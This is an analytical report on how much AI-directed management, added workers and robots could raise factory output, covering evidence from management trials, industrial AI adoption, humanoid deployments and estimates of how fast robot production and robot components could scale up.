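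The gains are larger if a more efficient plant can also buy more materials. If materials make up half its costs and grow in step with output, the gains of 11 and 18 per cent become about 22 and 40 per cent. Closing the entire gap would then multiply output by about 2.7, close to Forethought's factor of 3. But most of the gap comes from things no manager can copy, including prices, location, equipment and errors in the data.

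### Management advice in Indian textile plants

Surveys can't settle whether good management makes plants productive or productive plants can afford good managers. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Does Management Matter?*, a randomised trial at 17 large textile firms with 28 plants near Mumbai. According to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), consultants first spent about 15 days diagnosing each plant. They then spent about 15 days a month for four months at the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms, introducing 38 practices such as recording defects by type, maintaining machines regularly and paying staff by performance.

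Productivity at those plants rose by about 17 per cent within a year. Output rose by 9.4 per cent, and the rest of the gain presumably came from using less of inputs such as yarn and labour. Defects fell by roughly half, in factories where 19 per cent of the staff had been checking and mending cloth. The comparison plants also received the diagnosis, so the trial may understate the effect of advice compared with no advice.

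The increase came from changes that a digital worker could plausibly advise on, not from extra shifts, since the plants already ran 24 hours a day, all year. IPA reports that the firms had mostly not used the practices because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable. Digital workers could offer every plant in the world far more than the roughly 75 days of consulting that each treated plant received.

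Still, a 17 per cent gain is far less than a tripling. This was also a favourable place to look for gains, because the firms lacked practices that were already standard in American, European and Japanese firms. The same advice would help a factory in Ohio less. The sample of seventeen firms is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. They were still 19.7 percentage points ahead of the comparison plants, according to one researcher's account for the World Bank. Two of the most common reasons for the decline were that managers had left and that directors had no time. Digital workers don't resign and are rarely short of time, so they might well make such improvements last longer, provided the directors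 keep listening to them.

### AI in American factories

So far, using AI in factories has tended to lower productivity at first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a preliminary draft, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask plant managers about AI in 2021 and linked the answers to official production data. The questions covered scheduling, quality control, maintenance, safety, logistics and sales forecasting, and technologies such as machine vision. The survey predates the spread of chatbots, and few plants used much AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 per cent of about 28,500 plants surveyed reported any use.

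Plants that used AI one standard deviation more than otherwise similar plants were 1.33 per cent less productive. Tracking the same firms from 2012 to 2017 showed a productivity loss of about 2 per cent.

A third method gave a loss of 44 per cent. Plants that adopt AI may differ in other ways from those that don't, so McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The result applies to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample.

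Even for them, the 44 per cent estimate is doubtful. Plants without the skills gap used only slightly more AI, apparently about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. The underlying productivity difference is therefore only about 5 per cent, which the method scales up roughly twelvefold. It would also magnify the effect of any other small difference between the two groups of plants. The safer finding is a small average loss, with much larger losses at some plants.

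The draft also has evidence on why output suffers. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst. They gave up management practices that had worked, especially having ordinary workers review performance figures, and this can explain about half of their loss. A plant that relies on software to solve problems can lose its line workers' knowledge.

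Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster than others over those four years. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in output per worker. Across firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 per cent, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 per cent. These figures leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it was.

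Digital workers could shorten the early dip by doing some of the adjustment themselves, such as connecting old databases and rewriting schedules, and could keep asking production-line workers what they have noticed. They would also ease the shortage of expertise, which 12 per cent of managers named as a barrier to AI, though more named cost (43 per cent) or difficulty finding a use for AI (28 per cent). Rearranging a production line would still take time and reduce output while it was being done.

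More recent figures for manufacturing as a whole show little sign of a large gain. Output per hour rose in only 39 of 80 US manufacturing industries in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). The Productivity Institute reports that output per hour in manufacturing was 2.3 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but had grown by only about 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. Neither set of figures separates plants that use AI from the rest, so a large effect at a few advanced factories would not show up.

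### More workers and more shifts

Forethought's remaining factor is a doubling of the manual workforce as office workers move into manual jobs. Whether there are enough office workers for this depends on who counts as one. If 34 per cent of workers do remote work, moving all of them would multiply the manual workforce by only 1.5. If the term covers the 62 per cent of US workers in cognitive occupations, about six in ten of them would have to move to double the manual workforce. But that group includes sales staff and professionals, many of whom already work in person.

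If a factory adds no machines, new workers are most useful on extra shifts, provided the plant doesn't already run day and night. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Machines that run twice as many hours a day wear out sooner, and fitters have less time to maintain them.

The three factors are not independent either. Top firms are ahead partly because they have better workers, and instructing workers well is part of good management, so multiplying 2 by 3 counts some of the same gain twice. Better schedules and extra shifts also use the same idle machine hours. In the pump maker's case, a machine tool that already runs without interruption for 160 hours a week has almost no idle hours left. A well-run plant can absorb newcomers more easily, which may add to the combined gain, but the overlaps seem to have a larger effect. Forethought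 itself uses a gain of only 2 to 4 times from AI direction when it estimates how quickly factories could build more factories.

Smaller numbers seem easier to defend for the first years. Suppose workers become 1.2 to 1.5 times as productive, better management adds 10 to 40 per cent, and extra staff multiply output by between 1 (at plants that already run day and night) and 2 (at plants with one shift). Together these gains would raise output to between about 1.3 and 4.2 times today's level, before any deduction for overlap between them. These ranges are judgements too, and AI much better than any human manager might exceed them. But a gain near the top of the range would be enormous by historical standards, and it would depend mostly on using machines that now sit idle.

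Raising output also depends on materials. One pump maker can get more castings by outbidding its rivals, but they can't all do this at once. The Indian trial and the comparisons between American plants don't capture this limit because they cover individual plants.

Safety rules would also slow the rise in output. Crane operators and electricians often need a licence, and the law limits how many hours a day truck drivers may drive. Only about 1 per cent of the managers in McElheran and colleagues' survey named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards as a barrier to AI. But the question was about adopting software and cameras, so the answers don't show how much rules would hinder plants that put thousands of former office workers on night shifts near molten metal. A plant that doubles its workforce in a year has one newcomer for every experienced worker, and a headset can provide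 only part of the training.

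## Whether AI that can think can also do physical work

A growing factory could use robots instead of training former office workers. But a robot needs software even for things that any new recruit can already do, such as picking up a bolt. If an AI that does office work well can also control a robot, the supply of physical labour will depend mainly on how many robots an economy can build. If it can't, even very many robots would be useful only for the fairly short list of tasks they do reliably.

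### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a supervisor tells a robot in the pump factory to fit a bearing onto a shaft. Most current designs use a planning model, a policy, motor controllers and sensors to turn this instruction into motion, and each of them can fail.

The planning model, often a language model that also accepts images, divides the job into steps: find the tray, pick up a bearing, carry it to the shaft, push until it stops. It may miss that the shaft is still in its wrapping, or mark the job as finished when the bearing is only halfway on. Large models may also take a second or more to respond, while a bearing that rolls off the bench hits the floor in less than half a second.

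A faster program, which roboticists call a policy, therefore controls the movements. It takes in the latest camera images and joint positions many times a second and outputs the next small movement. Some policies learn from demonstrations, often hundreds of them, in which people steer the robot through the task by remote control. Such a policy does badly in situations that nobody demonstrated, and its own small errors lead it into them. If the gripper arrives a centimetre too far to the left, the camera view no longer matches the recordings, so the next movement may be worse. Other policies learn by trial and error in a simulation, where practice costs less than on a real robot. But simulators only approximate friction, soft materials and contact between surfaces, so a grip that works in simulation may slip on an oily bearing.

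Motor controllers adjust the current at least hundreds of times a second to make each joint follow the policy's output. Motor control is the most mature part of the system, though gears wear, motors overheat and an arm bends slightly under a heavy load.

When a robot fits a bearing onto a shaft, cameras and other sensors measure the result of each movement, and the robot's control policy corrects the next one. The robot's hand tends to block the camera's view just as the bearing touches the shaft. A person would then go by touch, but many robots can measure only the overall force on the wrist or the motors. With only that measurement, it can be hard to tell whether the bearing has jammed at a slight angle or is all the way on, because it stops moving in both cases.

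Many companies now combine planning and movement in a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. The Chinese company Galbot pairs this with a world model, which predicts the likely results of a movement. *Robot events in China highlight accelerating embodied intelligence innovation through industrial application* (闫, 2026) reports that the combination makes Galbot's robots less dependent on programs written for one task. It also reports that the company already has robots in battery plants run by CATL.

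### How errors add up over a shift

A factory job can involve more than a thousand actions a day, so a robot that succeeds 99 times out of 100 would fail more than ten times a day on average. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the American company Figure, describes such a job. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the company's Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. It had to place three parts in each 84-second cycle, to within 5 millimetres.

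A ten-hour shift has room for 428 such cycles, or 1,284 parts. If every part has the same independent chance of going wrong, the results are:

| Error rate per part | Average errors per shift | Chance of a shift without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.013 | 99% |

Figure's targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to need no human interventions during a shift. A robot that only just met the first target would still get about four cycles wrong per shift, and it would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the second. To have a 90 per cent chance of a shift with no errors, a robot could misplace only about one part in 12,000.

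The consequences of an error matter as much as the error rate. If a person can fix each error in five minutes, a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes up about six minutes per robot per shift, and one person could look after dozens of robots. The same rate would be intolerable if a crooked part damaged the fixture and stopped the assembly line. Errors also tend to come in clusters, because a worn gripper or a batch of bent parts causes many at once.

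### The argument from remote work to robots

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He thinks remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require the skills needed to run machinery: real-time control, spatial reasoning, the ability to predict how objects will move, and learning on the job.

Binder's evidence that the hardware is good enough comes from machines under human control. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. Operators have used remote-controlled submersibles to build underwater structures, and surgeons have operated through robots. Some amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable. In all these cases a person supplied the intelligence, and fairly crude machinery was enough. Binder adds that AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard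 boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

This is good evidence that much physical work doesn't require a mechanical copy of the human hand. It is weaker evidence about speed and cost. As Binder acknowledges, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so these machines never had to compete with a worker at a bench. The amputee also has advantages over a robot, including a lifetime of handling objects and the pull of the cable on the shoulder harness, which gives a rough sense of how hard the hook is gripping.

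The argument also depends on AI being able to do every remote job. Steering a robot over a video link is a remote job, so such an AI could operate a robot by definition. But companies may well have AI that does accounting, law and programming years before they have AI that can steer an excavator. During those years, a country could have an enormous number of digital workers and still be short of physical labor.

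### Moravec's paradox and computing power

Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, is a reason to expect AI to be worse at physical work than at thinking. Researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. By 1961, Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Computers have since become better than any human at chess, but researchers are still trying to build a robot that can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution had very little time to shape our ability to do algebra, so the skills that feel effortless are the more complicated ones.

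The best reply is that the paradox describes how particular methods have performed and isn't a law of nature. Recognising a cat in a photograph was also effortless for people but very hard for computers until researchers trained large neural networks on millions of pictures. Binder points out that the same general methods are now proving good at manipulating objects.

If physical skill needed far more computing power, however, it could remain expensive even after the methods worked. Bara cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for dexterous work, compared with 10^11 to 10^13 for a language model's reasoning. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so by these estimates a robot would need between one and a thousand chips. A thousand would make most robots uneconomic. But the estimates include computing for detailed physics simulation, which a robot doesn't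 need to run while it works, and the robots that now sort parcels don't have a thousand chips each.

### The shortage of physical data

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of how hard to squeeze a tomato or how a bolt feels when its thread is crossed, and videos show the movement but not the forces.

Tesla has the same problem with Optimus, the humanoid it is developing. The company collects driving data from millions of its cars, but Optimus has no such fleet, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla therefore plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks. Chinese organisations had opened more than 70 training grounds for robots by June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese robotics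 fair draws crowds as industry brews innovation* (2026). In The Standard's *China robot makers flock to Beijing show, seek path to mass adoption*, the robotics analyst Georg Stieler estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of the humanoids produced in 2026 could end up in "data factories", where they record training data instead of doing productive work.

If 10,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would accumulate 200,000 hours of experience daily, while a 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours. This suggests that money and a few years could relieve the shortage of data. A more capable AI might also need much less data, since people learn to drive in tens of hours. Digital workers could also help write better simulators. But robots learn less from thousands of hours with the same shelves and boxes than from the same number of hours spread across thousands of different workplaces.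 They will get that variety only when customers find them useful enough to buy.

### Hands, touch and redesigned work

The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and most robot hands have far fewer sensors. Teslarati reports that the hands remain the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to design. According to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*, Tesla also has to stop wear from limiting the robot's useful life, and the AI needs more work before it can handle open-ended tasks.

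Binder replies that production needs dexterity today because engineers designed it around people with hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a screwdriver if the screwdriver is part of its arm. In the pump factory, a fixture could hold the shaft straight while a press pushes the bearing on and measures the force, which would be more consistent than using a robot or human hand.

Redesign works best in new factories that make large numbers of the same thing. It helps much less with repairing a 20-year-old furnace, where a fitter may have to reach behind a panel and loosen a connector by feel. Equipment like this will be in use for decades. People could still do these jobs, and automating everything else would free many of them to do so. But the number of fitters would then limit how fast the automated work could expand.

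### Reliability and supervision

Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012, and Waymo is now licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles. Getting from a working demonstration to a modest commercial service took about four decades. Brooks argues more generally that hardware takes longer than software to spread.

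Cars are a harsh comparison because a car's error can kill someone, while a robot that drops a bearing can usually pick up another. A factory can also fence off its robots, fix the lighting and control which objects come down the line. And for most of those four decades, the software was far less capable than the AI Binder has in mind. For these reasons, factory robots might avoid much of the delay.

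Mistakes still have to be rare enough for robots to work without constant supervision. By Binder's calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in about 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works around the clock. If it worked 50 hours a week at 85 per cent of human speed and needed no help, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If every two robots needed one person to watch them at the same wage, that would take more than a year, and with one person per robot it would never happen. These figures leave out repairs and installation.

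### Robots in paid work

Binder's argument is about AI that does not exist yet, so data from current robots can't test it directly. The data do show how well robot bodies hold up and how far current control falls short, though most of the available numbers come from companies that sell robots.

The BMW trial produced some of the best data. Over 11 months, Figure's robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Once fully deployed, they worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots.

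Dividing the hours by the cars gives one car every 150 seconds, but the required cycle was 84 seconds. Either the robots were slower than required, or they spent much of their running time waiting for the assembly line. Figure gives targets for accuracy and human interventions but no results for either, so readers cannot tell how much help the robots needed. It does report that the forearm failed most often, partly because it packs many moving parts and electronics into a small, hot space. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model.

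Agility Robotics, another American company, announced in late 2025 that its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics firm GXO. This total shows that the robots did real work, but not how many hours they took or how often people had to step in.

Parcel sorting is a good job for an imperfect robot because most parcels survive a fall and a later scan can catch misrouted ones. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the Chinese company Robotera demonstrated a parcel sorter with a humanoid torso on a wheeled base. A sales representative told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the machines run continuously for 900 to 1,000 hours and are 85 per cent as effective as a human worker. The hours could mean the average time between breakdowns or the longest run so far. Global Times reported that a logistics robot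 at the same show sorted more than 1,000 items an hour. At that speed, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one mistake an hour.

Humanoid robots being tested at a mail centre in Guangzhou are probably a little less than half as fast as people. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) reports that the centre is testing eight robots, which put 800 parcels an hour onto the conveyors. The goal is 1,600 an hour by the second quarter of 2027, nearly the speed of human workers. It isn't clear whether 800 is the rate for one robot or for all eight. It is probably for one, because if it were for all eight, each would handle only 100 parcels an hour, and doubling that would still leave it far slower than a human sorter.

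Some systems have moved beyond trials. In Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026), a vice president of the Chinese company UBTech says that a sorting system it built with a logistics firm is running at customers' sites in South Korea and Australia. In the same article, Robotera's co-founder says that more customers now want to calculate their return on investment. But The Standard reports that large-scale adoption in China beyond pilot projects remains limited, and that the head of the carmaker Chery's robotics division thinks humanoids could take about a decade to mature before adoption accelerates.

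Human help is particularly easy to hide in a demonstration. To address this, the organisers of the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, gave remote-controlled runs half the weight of autonomous ones. In the household contest, a single human intervention made the whole run count as remote-controlled, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). Most robots in that contest could barely fold clothes in 2025. A year later, 闫 reports, they all folded clothes into neat squares, but only a few could use both arms together to put them on a hanger.

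### Tesla's account of Optimus

Tesla has reported less progress with its Optimus robots than it had planned. In January 2025 the company aimed to build several thousand of them that year, Fortune (2025) reported. On Tesla's earnings call a year later, an analyst asked how many were performing production tasks in its factories and how they had affected output. Musk replied that Optimus was still in research and development and was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". Electrek (2026) pointed out that he gave no number.

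In October 2026 Tesla said it had started producing its Optimus robot on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), the first robots will collect training data before they do productive work in Tesla's factories. Teslarati reports that Tesla plans to start delivering robots to other companies at the end of 2027. The start of production is therefore evidence that Tesla can build the robot, but not yet evidence that the robot can do productive work.

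On another of Tesla's calls, Musk said that no humanoid could yet do "generalized tasks" and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He has an obvious interest in belittling competitors, but he was also describing his own company's field.

He has also predicted that Optimus could be five times as productive as a person because it can work day and night, according to Deccan Herald. But a robot that never stopped, even to charge, would work only as many hours as 4.2 full-time workers, so it would have to work about 20 per cent faster than a person to reach five times the output. At 85 per cent of human speed, it would produce about 3.6 times as much as a person.

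### Arms, wheels and vehicles

For many jobs, a robot's human shape is a drawback. A robot on legs has to balance, carry its own battery and stay light enough not to crush anyone if it falls. An arm bolted to the floor can be heavier and stronger, runs on mains power, and always starts from the same place. At BMW, the humanoid only loaded the parts, while fixed arms did the welding. People who see a humanoid also tend to assume that it can do whatever a person can, as Brooks warns in Deccan Herald.

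Fixed robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Binder notes that they were limited because they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Digital workers could write these programs, adapt them when a part changes, and work out what to do when a casting arrives upside down. Factories already own millions of these arms, so digital workers could use them to increase output well before anyone builds a comparable number of humanoids. The arms would still need grippers, cameras and some rearrangement of the work around them.

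Robot makers increasingly put arms on wheels when the robot needs to move around. Several of the factory "humanoids" in Global Times' *With more new products, what stage has China's robotics sector reached?* (2026) are human-like only from the waist up, including MagicLab's D1, which picks up and carries materials, and Siasun's Songyi. Factory and warehouse floors are flat, so legs there mostly add cost and more joints that can fail.

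Vehicles are easier to control than hands. Driving consists of steering, accelerating and braking, while a humanoid with two good hands has dozens of joints to coordinate. Manipulation also consists largely of touching things, which a car should avoid. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without human supervision by October 2026, after eightfold growth in the third quarter, according to the company's summary in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, had no comparable record of paid work. Similar software could drive lorries, forklifts and excavators, which do much of the heavy work in construction and mining.

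A self-driving lorry could deliver a pump, but someone would still have to load and install it. Humanoid robots make the most sense for jobs like these, in cramped places designed for people. But these jobs depend heavily on touch, and they vary so much between sites that a robot gets little chance to repeat what it has practised.

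## How many robots are built and what limits a faster increase

Even an AI that could operate any robot would have to wait for someone to build the robots. The world's factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that compiles the most widely used figures. Factories had about 5 million robots in use, more than twice as many as seven years earlier.

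### What the counts include

IFR (2026) follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement. A welding arm qualifies, but a conveyor belt or a cart that carries boxes does not.

The stock of robots grows by less than the number installed each year, because old robots are retired. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report, gives more exact figures of about 603,000 installations and 5.08 million robots in use. If the stock was 9 per cent larger than a year earlier, it had grown by about 420,000. Roughly 180,000 of the new robots, or three in ten, therefore made up for retirements.

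IFR expects yearly robot installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year. At that pace, they would take ten years to double. IFR is forecasting what customers will order, so its figures don't show how many robots manufacturers could make if customers wanted far more.

Denain and Rivière (2026) began *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, by estimating how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

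| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research, marketing |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Varied, with a surge in military use |

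The estimate for arms is a little below IFR's total for industrial robots, which came out five months later. For wheeled robots, the closest comparison is in IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, which reports 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots for 2025. Of the professional robots, 117,500 move goods around warehouses, hospitals and similar places. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

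Most of the world's new robots clean floors or fly. Those that can pick up objects and fit them together are mainly the 600,000 or so industrial robots, whose production has been growing slowly. Quadruped robots have become much more common because Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90 per cent less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, with the cheapest at about $1,600. However, a quadruped without an arm can inspect equipment such as a pump but can't repair it.

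### How many humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots vary widely by source. IFR counted about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025, including only full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a humanoid must also look human and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though it doesn't need legs. IFR excludes consumer and military models.

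Denain and Rivière's estimate is more than twice as high. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) puts China's yearly humanoid shipments at 14,400, or eight in ten of the world's total. That implies about 18,000 worldwide, presumably for 2025. Smaller robots for universities, shows and hobbyists, and sales by companies outside IFR's sample, probably account for much of the difference from IFR's 7,000.

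Humanoid production rose sharply in 2026. At a briefing in Beijing on 19 October, Wei Wei of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said the country expected to make more than 100,000 humanoids that year. Zhang Jiaqi (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, reports that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June. That figure could cover only the first half of 2026 or all the humanoids China had ever made.

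The 40,000 figure is more likely to be output for the first half of 2026 than a running total. ITHome's *今年上半年我国人形机器人产量超 4 万台，预计全年将突破 10 万台*, a Chinese account of the same briefing, gives it as first-half output. If it were a running total, first-half output would have been closer to 25,000, and manufacturers would have needed to make another 75,000 by December to reach the forecast of 100,000. Gong and Zhou (2026), in *今年我国人形机器人整机产量有望突破10万台*, had reported the same forecast in July and specified that it was for complete machines, which excludes separate arms or torsos. Neither account of the October briefing gives a figure for the third quarter.

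The ministry's numbers are much higher than those of some private forecasters. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and in June to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). If the ministry is right, Chinese companies had made more than four fifths of the 50,000 by the end of June. The bank may have been too cautious again. But it forecasts shipments while the ministry counts production, so some of the robots may have been unsold. The ministry may also count small machines that the bank leaves out. Small humanoids for consumers have begun to appear in China, according to the market research firm IDC, cited by ITHome.

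Reports about individual companies need similar care. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the robot maker Agibot "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June. That is almost certainly the company's total since it was founded three years ago, because building 15,000 robots in June alone would have meant making more than a third of China's half-year output in one month.

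### How fast production has grown in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work. Billions of people do such work, so buyers would want far more robots than anyone makes, and money would hardly be a constraint. To estimate how manufacturers would respond, Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand, and compared how fast yearly production grew before and after the rise. In the table below, a multiplier of 2 means production doubled every year, and the last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

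| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

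Carmakers converted their plants to make military vehicles, and output grew for years before collapsing as soon as the orders stopped. Synthetic rubber production accelerated the most, but the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build even with heavy government funding. Production of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, accelerated the least. Yet workshops raised their output to over 2 million a year without conventional factories, so makers of a simple product can evidently expand production without waiting for new plants.

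Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock multiplies the annual growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. Quadruped production now doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. A demand shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and about 5-fold a year, so production would double every five to seven months (they say five to eight). For mature types of robot, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

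The same calculation for robotic arms gives a doubling time of 10 to 20 months, because arm production has been growing by only 9 per cent a year. Denain and Rivière don't estimate arm production after a shock. If factories were installing 700,000 industrial robots a year at the end of 2027, three years of such growth would raise annual installations to somewhere between 2.5 and 10 million. Arms are already useful in factories, so their growth may matter more than that of humanoids in the first few years.

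A shock may not multiply whatever growth rate came before it, though. Before the war in Ukraine, the United States and the EU had kept shell production roughly constant because they didn't need more, and the 70 per cent yearly growth that followed depended on how fast plants could expand. A product whose output is already growing quickly, such as a humanoid robot, may have less room to accelerate. Denain and Rivière also point out that wartime governments can order entire industries to change what they make, which gave the historical cases an advantage. But robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have stronger reasons to solve problems quickly.

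### Building and staffing the factories

Most of the difficulty in building a robot factory is in setting up the production line, which means installing precise equipment, adjusting it and teaching people to run it. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think the plant is a good comparison because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid. They expect new robot factories in China to take six to nine months if money is not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

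Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, needed eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. But converting a plant means giving up the cars it made, and the number of suitable plants is limited.

Much of the difference between eight months in Shanghai and two years elsewhere presumably comes from permits, planning and coordinating contractors. Digital workers could help with all of these, except where officials are slow to decide. They couldn't make concrete set faster, and someone would still have to level each machine and run it until the parts came out right.

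Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, the factory where Agility Robotics makes its Digit humanoids. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it will reach only 60 per cent of the target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, making 10 million a year would require about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

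Building such a plant takes about 2,000 people, so building 20 at once would take 40,000. Denain and Rivière estimate that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, based on the ratio of operating staff to builders at battery and car plants. Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train people while the plants were under construction.

The staffing estimate looks too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number per square foot, 110 million square feet of factory would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's plan implies more staff than a car plant needs, and they expect large factories to be more efficient. Large factories may well be, but the difference is a factor of at least six. RoboFab also makes only 150 to 500 robots a year now, so the floor-space estimate depends on a target that the factory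 is far from reaching. Even 800,000 workers would be a small part of China's manufacturing workforce, so staff probably wouldn't be the main limit there. The 800,000 doesn't include the people who make the parts.

### Reducers and other parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot's joint needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière identify reducers as the part most likely to run short. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid they use as a model needs six, mainly for heavily loaded joints such as those at the thighs. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The world also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows, and each robot needs four, so the limit is the same.

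They made similar estimates for other parts. The right-hand column below shows how much production of each would have to grow to supply 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year from current output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Drive heavily loaded joints | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | Drive elbows and similar joints | 500,000 | 20 times |
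| Strain wave reducers | Drive wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | Measure the twisting force at a joint | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Ball screws | Do the same at lower loads | 2.5 million | 4 times |
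| Motion controllers | Coordinate the joints | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

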